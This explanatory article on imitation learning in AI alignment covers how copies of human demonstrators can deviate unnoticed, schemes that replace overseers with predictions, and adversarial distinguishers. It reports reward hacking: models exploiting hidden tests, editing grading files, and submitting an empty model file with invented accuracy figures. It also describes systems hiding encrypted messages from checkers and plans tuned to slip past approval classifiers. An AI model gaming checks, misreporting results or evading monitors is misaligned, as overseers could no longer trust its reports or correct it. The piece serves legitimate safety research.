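# Undetected imitation errors and the alignment proposals that rely on imitating humans

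## What imitating a human is meant to guarantee, and what an unnoticed error is

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying examples of behaviour, usually a person's. Much of machine learning fits that description even when it isn't called imitation learning. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators and transcription systems copy human transcribers. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe use the same kind of training to have a system do what a trusted person would do in its place, on the grounds that an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as safe as that person. Real copies are inexact, however, and the people who check them may miss some errors.

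The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour is copied, and the imitator is the system that copies it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both as policies, which are rules that give the probability of each possible action in each situation. Policies use probabilities because people are inconsistent. Someone may answer the same question differently on different days, and a perfect imitator would give each answer with the same probability as that person. A deviation is any difference between the imitator's policy and the demonstrator's. A reviewer is a human who inspects the imitator's outputs for errors or harm.

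A person cannot literally stand in a machine's place, so that phrase needs a definition. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests picturing a user who operates the machine by remote control. The user's outputs then have the same format as the machine's, and the imitator has to predict them from what the machine's sensors record.

### Why an exact copy would be safe

Christiano calls such a system a "copycat" and says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would have done so. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that if a system correctly pursued the goal of doing what a trusted human would have done after some thought, the outcome would be no worse than if that human had the system's abilities.

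*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the idea to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy and easy to tell from a person, whereas Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to copy people well. The argument is simple and has some force, but it concerns the catastrophe as a whole, and the individual outputs leading up to it might look quite ordinary.

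Reinforcement learning offers no such assurance. A scoring rule rates what the system does, and training strengthens whatever scored well, however the system achieved the score. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this contrast in a 2018 critique of Christiano's plans, which MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published with Christiano's replies. A developer who wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can run the program, check whether it solves the cube, and train on the result. No comparable test shows that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky wrote that an exact imitation of a human would have "exactly the same alignment properties as the human", so it would add a hidden behavior like this only if the human would. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but thought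 it implausible that anyone could achieve it.

Current models do achieve scores in ways nobody intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete half of the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

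One comparison links this habit to reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%. The rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and then went through reinforcement learning. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model. It read the checking script, inferred that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Because the two systems differ in their whole later training, the gap is strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with taking shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

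*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. The rate at which the models exploited flawed tasks rose by between 32% and 170%. The rise was smallest in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models, both trained with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with an imitator picking up its demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones.

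The safety argument therefore needs a particular demonstrator whom people have reason to trust, but today's language models learn from almost everything people have written. Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that such broad imitation need not limit a system to human ability, because the system draws on many people at once and can add software tools, fast search and copies of itself.

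### How a copy can differ from the original

How much of the guarantee remains depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky argued that a copy of Christiano that was 5 IQ points duller but otherwise identical would still be fairly safe, whereas if we knew only that a copy passed for human under inspection, we would have no guarantee about anything humans cannot detect. We can distinguish three kinds of deviation.

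Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, a method for comparing machine text with human text, treat a model's inability to produce something a person plausibly would write as one of two basic errors. One cause is the common practice of discarding the less likely words before the model picks its next one. Christiano's example of a block-stacking robot suggests that failing to reproduce some human behaviour can do harm. A human stacks the blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure. On many natural definitions of the closest copy, the robot should then fail every time, because failing is the only human behaviour it can closely reproduce.

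An imitator can also add behaviour that the demonstrator would never produce. Pillutla and colleagues give the example of text that repeats itself in ways no human writer would. Yudkowsky's cube-solver with its hidden transmitter would be another example if an imitator wrote such a program and the demonstrator never would have. Added behaviour directly violates the guarantee that imitation is meant to provide, but it need not be harmful. For example, the robot's user would like it to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. The contamination rate, written ε, is the share of the imitator's outputs that are of a harmful kind the demonstrator would never produce.

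Finally, an imitator can match the demonstrator on every familiar input but differ on unfamiliar ones. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then found that every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, and that the network had learned to sort pictures by brightness. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a documented case from medicine. A model trained on labelled chest scans to identify pneumonia had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

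An imitator that acts over many steps can cause its own unfamiliar inputs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda observe that one mistake can lead to completely different events, and the system may end up in situations that look nothing like its training. They cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that if an imitator errs at rate r per action in the situations the demonstrator meets, its errors over a run of T actions of its own can grow as large as T²r. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. At one error in 10,000 actions and a run of 100 actions, the bound is 1. A better training method lowers it to Tr, here 0.01, but only in environments where the imitator can more or less recover from a mistake.

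### What it means for an error to go unnoticed

"Unnoticed" can mean that a reviewer who reads one output sees nothing wrong with it. This can happen because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels and might plagiarise a book, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader with only the new book would have little evidence of the theft, even if they were much more intelligent than the system, although it would be obvious with the two books side by side.

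"Unnoticed" can also mean that a statistical comparison of many outputs shows no difference. Pillutla and colleagues compared human and machine writing using 5,000 generated passages per setting, sorted into clusters of similar text. If an imitator does something inhuman once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 5,000 would contain no instance of it about 61% of the time, and a single instance would hardly change the count in its cluster. A 95% chance of sampling at least one instance would require about 30,000 outputs, and someone would still have to recognise it.

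An error is unnoticed in the most demanding sense when no feasible computation on the outputs could find it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that generates pictures of cats and hides messages to an accomplice in the lowest-order bits of each image, which would be random noise in an ordinary picture. If the system encrypts the messages with the accomplice's public key, a checker without the matching private key has no effective way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones.

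An error that no feasible computation can detect will also be missed by reviewers and statistical tests, but each of those two can catch errors that the other misses. A statistical test would probably miss a threat of violence that appears in one of 10,000 letters, though anyone who read that letter would notice it. A reviewer could miss a slight bias towards one supplier in a long series of purchasing decisions, because each decision looks reasonable and the bias is visible only in the total.

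### Measuring a deviation

Arguments about imitation often rest on a claim that the imitator is "close" to the demonstrator, but "close" has several mathematical meanings. Suppose a human always performs action A, and an imitator performs action B instead once in 10,000 times.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much evidence each sample from one distribution gives against another. For distributions P and Q it is

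KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible actions x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The order of P and Q matters a great deal.

KL(human‖imitator) describes an observer who watches the human. The observer always sees A, which the human is more likely to produce than the imitator by a factor of 1/0.9999. The logarithm of that factor is about 0.0001 nats, so it takes about 10,000 observations to shift the odds by a factor of 2.7. In general, if the imitator copies the human perfectly except for a contamination rate ε, this divergence is −ln(1−ε), which is close to ε when ε is small.

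KL(imitator‖human) describes an observer who watches the imitator. This observer also sees A almost every time, but a single B shows that this is not the human, who never does B. The term for B divides by the human's probability of doing B, which is zero, so the whole divergence is infinite, however rare B is.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is "performs B" and the distance is 0.0001. The order of the distributions does not matter. At this distance, if both sources are equally likely to have produced an action, someone who sees only that action can correctly guess its source at most 50.005% of the time.

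Michael Cohen and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an outcome that is impossible under a trusted policy is also impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. The infinite value therefore gives protection only when the human's probability of the action is exactly zero. The table repeats the example for a human who performs B once in a million times.

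| Measure | Human never performs B | Human performs B once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| KL(human‖imitator) | 0.0001 nats | 0.00009 nats |
| KL(imitator‖human) | infinite | 0.00036 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The imitator in the right-hand column performs B a hundred times as often as the human does, but all three numbers are tiny. Infinite values are also awkward to work with, so Pillutla and colleagues compare each distribution with a mixture of the two. For an equal mixture, the infinite entry in the table becomes about 0.00002 nats.

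The direction of the KL divergence affects what a system learns as well as how people grade it. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) links KL(human‖imitator) to behaviour cloning, which trains a system to predict the demonstrator's actions. Where demonstrators did a task in several distinct ways, systems trained in that direction often behaved unsafely, while systems trained on KL(imitator‖human) copied some of the human ways and dropped the rest. But KL(imitator‖human) can rate a useless robot as the better copy. In Christiano's example, a robot that always knocks the pile over is about 3 nats from the human, while one that stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand trials is infinitely far away, because the human never stacks them slowly.

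None of these measures takes account of what B is. A KL(human‖imitator) of 0.0001 nats is consistent with an imitator that sabotages one job in 10,000, and also with one that chooses between two polite replies 50.7% to 49.3% where the human splits them evenly. So a small divergence cannot by itself show that a copy is safe. Any proposal that relies on a copy must also establish whether its safety argument still holds if some deviations go unnoticed, and whether harmful behaviour would be more common in those deviations than elsewhere.

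## Replacing a human overseer with a prediction of that overseer

One early proposal builds the imitator into a larger system to replace the person who would otherwise approve or reject that system's decisions. Christiano described it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. In 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how wrong predictions would affect such a system. Yudkowsky raised a kind of error that someone could miss no matter how many individual decisions they checked.

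### How the scheme works

Christiano starts with a system that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or fights a war. Letting it follow a simple rule is risky. For example, a rule to buy any asset whose price is expected to rise by tomorrow would allow illegal or unethical purchases. But having a person check every decision is slow and expensive.

Under Christiano's scheme, each time the system needs feedback it flips a biased coin, which lands heads with probability, say, 0.001%. If it lands heads, the system sends a human the relevant context and asks for a judgement. Whether or not it asks, the system predicts what the human would say if asked, and acts on the prediction. Only one decision in 100,000 reaches a person, so that person can spend hours on a choice the machine made in a second. Here the overseer is the demonstrator and the predictor is the imitator.

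Consultations with the real human overseer keep that person in practice and supply training data, but they do not restrain the system, because the human's answer can arrive long after it has acted.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the checked decisions are a random sample of all the system's decisions, because the coin is flipped after each decision and the system cannot foresee the result. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well when checked must also behave well when unchecked. The tank-spotting network lacked this protection because its training photographs differed from the pictures it would later have to classify. Random checks provide good evidence about the system's average behavior but little about rare cases, since a critical decision that comes up only once has a 99.999% chance of going unchecked.

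Kumar (2016) describes a research grant for this idea in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. The project summary lists harm from incorrect predictions of the human operator as a problem the work must solve.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The 2015 exchange took place in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry about advanced AI that carries out people's limited orders and leaves long-term goals to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. Yudkowsky thought a genie might be much easier to build safely than an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Christiano objected that a genie would need a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The human might need advice from other AI systems, which would need their own humans, so the effort could grow exponentially.

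Christiano therefore proposed a conversion. Take any genie that behaves safely with human involvement. Wherever it would consult a human, a "pseudo-genie" does so only with small probability, and otherwise behaves as if it had received the feedback it predicts. Christiano made two claims about the result:

- **The weak claim.** The pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.
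- **The strong claim.** If the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.

The weak claim is nearly a truism, since the same machine with the same inputs should do the same things. On its own, it gives little reassurance, because no predictor is always accurate. The strong claim is the important one for unnoticed errors, because if it is true and the original genie is safe, only glaring mistakes can cause a catastrophe.

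Christiano believed this because he thought the catastrophes people fear come from an AI that intelligently pursues alien goals, and mispredicting a person does not usually produce one. A pseudo-genie needs very little understanding of its user to predict that they won't give an order that foreseeably leads to their own death. In a related post on Arbital, Christiano described the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants would still ask questions and avoid manipulation, and would arrive at the right behaviour.

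Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and named some things that could. One involves the overseer's memory. A person who answers a real genie's 100th question has already answered the previous 99. If the coin sends each decision to a person with a probability of only 0.001%, someone asked about the 100th decision has only about a 0.1% chance of having seen any of the previous 99. The predictor might forecast this person's answers perfectly and still differ from the experienced overseer it replaces. Supplying the history as context would help, though reading about 99 decisions may affect a person differently from making them.

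Another danger is that the system might search for plans that the predictor will approve. It can submit a million versions of a plan to a predictor, far more than a human could review. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000, it will approve about ten of a million harmful versions. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to get past a classifier of objectionable orders, but said that this optimisation should never happen, because the pseudo-genie would apply the classifier only to orders it predicted a human would give. The conversion is therefore safer if the system predicts an order and then carries it out than if it searches for orders that the predictor will accept.

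Yudkowsky also worried about failures that involve no prediction error. A powerful system might find a proposal that would kill its overseer and correctly predict that the overseer would approve it by mistake. This doesn't refute the weak claim, since a genie that consulted the real overseer would fail too, but it shows that assuming a safe genie means assuming a lot. Christiano replied that the claim was only "one step of ten" in a larger programme.

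### An error that is obvious only to the human

Yudkowsky's main objection to the strong claim was that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable given the data. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, which appalls the human.

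The AI has reasoned correctly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting the next result from a run of earlier ones, gives a 10 in 11 chance of a tenth "red". The AI would also have no particular reason to flag the tenth barrel as doubtful, because it looks like the other nine from outside.

The hidden contents stand for features of human judgement that cannot be worked out from evidence and intelligence alone. In the Arbital exchange, Yudkowsky's examples include people's basic values and their reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer, or to someone who offers a tiny chance of a vast reward. Nine ordinary decisions may reveal nothing about how a person would respond to blackmail. Yudkowsky concluded that the possible difference between what a human finds objectionable and what a good model of the human would predict is "exactly the case" for keeping people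 in the loop.

Whether this example contradicts the strong claim depends on what "obviously wrong" means. If it means obvious to a human who sees the case, the claim may still hold, but there might be no human looking when the tenth barrel arrives. If it means obvious to the predictor, which could then stop and ask, the barrels are a counterexample.

Christiano responded in Arbital to a similar worry from Yudkowsky, that a predictor might come to model people as maximising some quantity, get that quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because this scored highest. Christiano was unconvinced, because such a forecast would look comically bad to any human, but acknowledged that the dispute depended on how hard it would be for a machine to notice this, and asked how far the error seems obvious "just because we are humans predicting humans". The barrels example shows that reasonable predictors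 can make such errors, but it does not settle that question, because a capable predictor would have far more evidence than nine earlier answers, including a great deal of text showing that people do not want to be killed.

### An objection that never comes

Yudkowsky's other objection is that small errors can add up. Suppose a genie relies on its human to check for a problem from ten different angles, and the human has a 40% chance of catching it on each check. A miss is more likely than a catch each time, so a predictor can reasonably forecast ten misses in a row. But if the checks are independent, a real person would miss the problem all ten times in only 0.6% of cases. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because people who miss one check tend to miss the others for the same reason, so a genie that consulted the real human would probably fail as well.

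In a more worrying version, the human would make an important statement in at least one of every 100 rounds of commands. Silence is the natural prediction for any given round, but silence in all 100 is catastrophic. Suppose the statement is an objection, and the human has an independent 1% chance of raising it in each round. A predictor that always outputs the most likely response is right in 99% of rounds and never objects.

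| Number of rounds | Chance that a real person never objects | Chance that this predictor never objects | Total variation distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 100% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100% | 0.99996 |

If 100 silent rounds were enough for a catastrophe, the genie would fail more than a third of the time even with a real overseer, so it would already be unsafe. The example is much stronger if a catastrophe takes 1,000 silent rounds, because the real overseer stays silent throughout in only about one in 23,000 runs, while the predictor does so in every run.

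Checking single rounds would not reveal the fault, because in most rounds the person would also have said nothing. In the roughly ten rounds out of 1,000 where the person would have objected, the predictor's silence looks like a reasonable miss, because an objection had a 1-in-100 chance of happening.

Accuracy scores can favour the worse predictor. Christiano's description does not specify whether the system acts on the likeliest response or draws one at random according to the predicted probabilities. A predictor that samples objects in a random 1% of rounds. It matches the person's actual response in 98.02% of rounds (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), compared with 99% for the predictor that never objects, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the one that never objects. Yet the sampling predictor is as likely as the person to go 100 or 1,000 rounds without objecting. Some of its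 objections would come in the wrong rounds, but in Yudkowsky's example a single objection in any round is enough.

Testing whole sequences also exposes the error, because the overseer would almost certainly object at least once in 1,000 rounds. Pooling single consultations has a similar effect. Among 300 of them, there is a 95% chance of at least one real objection, and among 1,000 there would be about ten, while the predictor would predict none. But if the coin triggers a consultation in only 0.001% of rounds, collecting 300 consultations takes 30 million rounds, and a real overseer would have objected about 300,000 times by then. Sharing data between many machines, as Christiano suggests, would collect the consultations sooner but would not reduce the number of missed objections.

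Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that after 99 silent rounds a person would be very likely to speak in the 100th, so predicting silence there would be a plain error. That reply is correct if the rounds depend on one another. Suppose the person objects exactly once in every 100 rounds, at a random point. If the person has not yet objected, the chance of an objection is 1% in round 1, 2% in round 51, 50% in round 99 and 100% in round 100. A good predictor that keeps track of earlier rounds will object by the end, but one that treats each round separately never will. Yudkowsky answered that a system with only partial coverage of human behaviour might well make this error, and that there might be no final round, just a gradual decline over a million rounds. If the rounds are independent, keeping track does not help, because the chance of an objection never rises above 1%.

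Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano suggested a classifier that picks out orders to which a human would object vigorously with 1% probability. A system that stopped at every such order would not fall permanently silent. In this example, however, it would stop in every round and so require the human effort that the scheme was meant to save.

This omission also weakens the argument from the crater. A slightly mistaken system reaches the right place because people correct it, but here the predictor leaves out those corrections.

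### What the two agreed on and what they did not

Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano mostly agreed about the weak claim. He also mostly agreed with Christiano's summary that, given good enough predictions of humans, an AI that works well with human involvement can become one that works well with very little. His condition was that "good enough" must mean actually accurate, not just reasonable given earlier data.

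Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a genie could predict its overseer well enough to replace them. Yudkowsky expected that most genies worth building could not reliably predict people at the most critical moments, and thought that doing so in every case might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level. In the Arbital exchange he argued that a cautious genie could make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term impact of burrito-making AI on society. Christiano doubted that a genie could avoid doing harm unless it could predict what its user would count as harm. If so, a genie that consults a human needs much the same predictions as one that replaces the human with predictions, and keeping a human in every decision adds less safety than it seems to.

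Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much error a system can tolerate. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. He guessed that Christiano did not share his sense that seemingly minor faults lead to disaster. They disagreed about this again when they later debated amplification, in which a model copies a human who consults copies of the model.

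Experiments could in principle narrow the disagreement. Christiano argued in another discussion on Arbital that it is an empirical question which parts of human judgement are hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might not arrive before the critical stage. A simple model might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems were just like its training problems.

Christiano had set aside the possibility that an AI might believe it is in a simulation where an adversarial superintelligence is about to replace the human, and so make predictions that look obviously and badly wrong. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, still listed this among the unsolved problems, along with a version that doesn't involve a simulation. In that version, the predictor learns to forecast whatever answer comes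 back as training data. If it predicts that a hostile AI or government will control that data by the time the answer arrives, its best forecast is the hostile answer, and the system acts on it. Dai also asked whether an approximate prediction of a person might describe "a human-like agent with non-human values".

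## Imitators trained to fool a distinguisher

If accuracy is the only score, a predictor that never objects can beat one that objects as often as the real overseer does. Adversarial imitation replaces that fixed score with a second trained system, the distinguisher, which predicts whether an output came from the demonstrator or the imitator. The imitator scores well when the distinguisher attributes its output to the demonstrator. Nobody has to list in advance the ways a copy might go wrong, because the distinguisher is trained to find them, but training can only remove the deviations it finds.

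### How the training works

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2014 as generative adversarial networks, or GANs, and Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon extended it to imitating behaviour in 2016. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop with two steps. In the first, the distinguisher scores how much each of the imitator's outputs looks like the demonstrator's, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the second, the imitator stays fixed while the distinguisher learns from a new batch of outputs from the imitator and the demonstrator, each labelled with its source.

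Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give the formula for the best possible distinguisher. If half the outputs come from each source, the chance that output x is the demonstrator's is

D(x) = P(x) / ( P(x) + Q(x) ),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator produce x. Take the overseer who objects in 1% of rounds and an imitator that almost never does. An objection is then almost certainly human, so it scores close to 100%, while silence scores 49.7%. Training therefore pushes the imitator to object more. If it overshoots and objects in 5% of rounds, an objection scores only 17% and silence scores 51%. The two scores are equal only when the imitator objects in exactly 1% of rounds, so this method corrects the fault that an accuracy score rewards.

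The method also helps with long tasks. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), Ho and Ermon's version was meant to handle the unfamiliar situations an imitator gets into. The imitator trains on its own runs, so the distinguisher evaluates what it does after a mistake. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues found that a model trained to predict human stories word by word tended to get stuck in repetitive loops, and that further training against a distinguisher brought its stories closer to the human ones.

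### What the ideal end point guarantees

With the best possible distinguisher and unlimited data, training the imitator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution and the demonstrator's. This is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, so an imitator that fully succeeds is an exact copy of the demonstrator and equally safe.

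An ideal distinguisher would also be very sensitive to rare actions that the imitator performs too often. If the human performs action B once in a million times and the imitator does so once in 10,000, the formula gives any single B only a 1% chance of having come from the human.

A real distinguisher has to learn this from examples, which may not exist. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The adversarial phase made two passes over 200,000 prompts. At one response per prompt, an action the imitator takes once in 10,000 outputs would appear about 40 times. An action it takes once in a million outputs would have a one in three chance of appearing at all.

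Real distinguishers also have limited size. Arora and colleagues proved that an imitator can fool every distinguisher up to a given size while its distribution remains very far from the target. Their result implies that an imitator could pass even if it could only reproduce a memorised list of the demonstrator's outputs, provided the list was long enough. The required length grows only slightly faster than the number of adjustable parameters in the distinguisher.

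Adversarial training seems prone to this failure, in which the imitator leaves out some of the behaviour it is meant to copy. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, an adversarially trained imitator concentrated on the behaviours it could reproduce, while one trained on prediction spread its probability over every possible output. Omitting behaviours is usually safer than adding them, unless the imitator omits the overseer's objections.

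### What a distinguisher can miss

In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compared ways of training imitators. One advantage of training against a distinguisher is that it can reveal that an imitator is doing badly. For example, if humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can check each grid and find the wrong ones. Another advantage is that if an efficient imitation of the human exists, the imitator can score well by adopting it. The disadvantage is that the imitator may differ from humans in important ways that are hard to detect, for example by hiding messages in the pictures it produces.

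Sudoku is a favourable case because checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so a fairly weak distinguisher can catch a much stronger imitator. Plagiarism by the novel-writing system is harder to detect than to commit. Whether a distinguisher catches a deviation therefore depends on how hard that deviation is to detect, as well as on which of the two systems is more capable overall.

Taylor and colleagues described a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content. An imitator trained against it would learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct.

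Something similar happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on 22,000 human bug fixes. The imitator and the distinguisher both began as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. When the distinguisher's score was its only reward, the imitator learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its programs did not pass their tests more often. When the researchers also required a fix to pass its tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. They concluded that style is easier to learn from examples than correctness, because anyone can see the size of an edit, but judging whether it works requires understanding the program. Subtle sabotage would probably be closer to correctness in this respect, so the result is a bad sign for relying on a distinguisher alone.

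Distinguishers also rely on shortcuts. When the same researchers showed theirs whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the imitator's stories fluctuated widely during training. Showing it short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the distinguisher to a list of named properties, so that people can see what contributes to its score. But with either restriction, the imitator is not penalized for deviations that the description or list leaves out.

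A distinguisher can have blind spots even without such limits. *Limitation Learning* (2025) reports a dialogue experiment in which random replies usually failed to fool the distinguisher, but some scored highly.

### How strong the distinguisher must be

In a 2016 talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor raised the question of how far the distinguisher's intelligence must exceed the imitator's, if at all. A less intelligent distinguisher might overlook subtle ways in which the imitator behaves unlike any person.

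Theory suggests that no practical margin is enough in every case. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some simple imitators produce outputs that are far from the target but that no polynomial-size distinguisher can detect. A distinguisher has polynomial size if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An exponentially large distinguisher could detect these imitators, but nobody could build one for a problem of realistic size. The researchers constructed the imitators by hand from a pseudorandom generator, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find one.

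*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves a related result about processes with yes-or-no outcomes. Every such process has an imitator, of some size s, that no distinguisher of size up to s¹⁰⁰ can tell from the real process with an advantage of more than 10 percentage points. The sizes in the proof can be astronomically large, so the result has little direct bearing on real systems. The 10-point tolerance is also very loose for safety purposes, because an imitator that did something obviously harmful in 5% of cases could still meet it.

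A tighter tolerance may require a much larger model. Cao and Vempala (2025) showed in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that training on prediction alone can produce a model that fools every distinguisher up to a chosen size. But their bound on the model's size grows with the fourth power of the precision, so tightening the tolerance from 10% to 0.01% would raise the bound a trillionfold.

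*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) found that a richer set of distinguishers can tell more distributions apart, but what they learn is less certain to hold beyond the training examples. For example, a large enough distinguisher could memorise all 22,000 human bug fixes and call everything else machine-made, which would teach the imitator nothing about programming.

If the distinguisher is far ahead, the imitator may also have little to learn from, because all its attempts look equally bad. Christiano noted in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that experiments with GANs had shown that the two need to be roughly matched. Chi and colleagues trained both systems on GPT-5-Chat's responses before the adversarial phase. After that phase, another language model, GPT-4o, gave the 7-billion-parameter imitator an average score of 50.8. When the imitator skipped the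 initial training, the score fell to 49.7, which the researchers attribute to the distinguisher telling the two sources apart too easily at the start. When the distinguisher skipped it, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 that the imitator model got from ordinary training on the same responses.

So training works best when the imitator and distinguisher are evenly matched, but the safety argument requires a distinguisher that is much better than the imitator at detecting every deviation that matters. A developer could train with an evenly matched distinguisher and then test the finished imitator with a much stronger one. This would catch more deviations, but it would not help with the ones that Chen and colleagues describe.

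The distinguisher also has to keep learning as the imitator changes. When Chi and colleagues stopped training theirs, the imitator learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the distinguisher kept learning, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps.

However, continuing to train the distinguisher isn't always enough. Christiano warned in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that a distinguisher trained only against the latest imitator might cycle with it forever, and suggested training against all the imitator's past strategies. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) confirms that the score depends on which of the imitator's outputs the distinguisher learns from, and makes the score more stable by adding comparisons that persist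 during training.

An up-to-date distinguisher can be very effective against misbehaviour that it can see. Damani and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and the file that tested its answers, and the model could alter the file to get full marks. Models trained by reinforcement learning cheated in this way more than 96% of the time without a distinguisher and 1% of the time with one. With the distinguisher, cheating began to spread early in training but soon fell back, probably because the distinguisher had learned to treat it as a sign that a machine wrote the answer.

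In this experiment, 10% of the demonstrations also involved cheating, so an exact copy would have cheated about ten times as often as the imitator did. This deviation was welcome, but it shows that a low rate of misbehaviour is not evidence of an accurate copy. The cheating was also easy to detect, and the researchers do not claim that their method will always prevent it.

### Meeting halfway

Some deviations occur because the imitator can't do what the demonstrator does, as with the robot that could only stack blocks slowly. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested that the human should adapt too. The human must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to make the distinguisher think that the imitator did the work. The imitator still tries to pass for the human. In the robot example, the human would start stacking blocks slowly.

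Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates this with a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the imitator can't learn to do, and the distinguisher learns that anyone who collects a star is human. The imitator may then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as the human. The human player can discover this rule by inspecting the distinguisher, or by trying different moves and watching its guesses, and then stop collecting stars. The distinguisher then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

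Sometimes the human and the imitator can both do a task but share no way of doing it. For example, if the human can only walk and the imitator can only crawl, both can move, but not in the same way. Christiano calls the behaviors they share the "intersection" of their abilities, and notes that it may be much weaker than the abilities of either.

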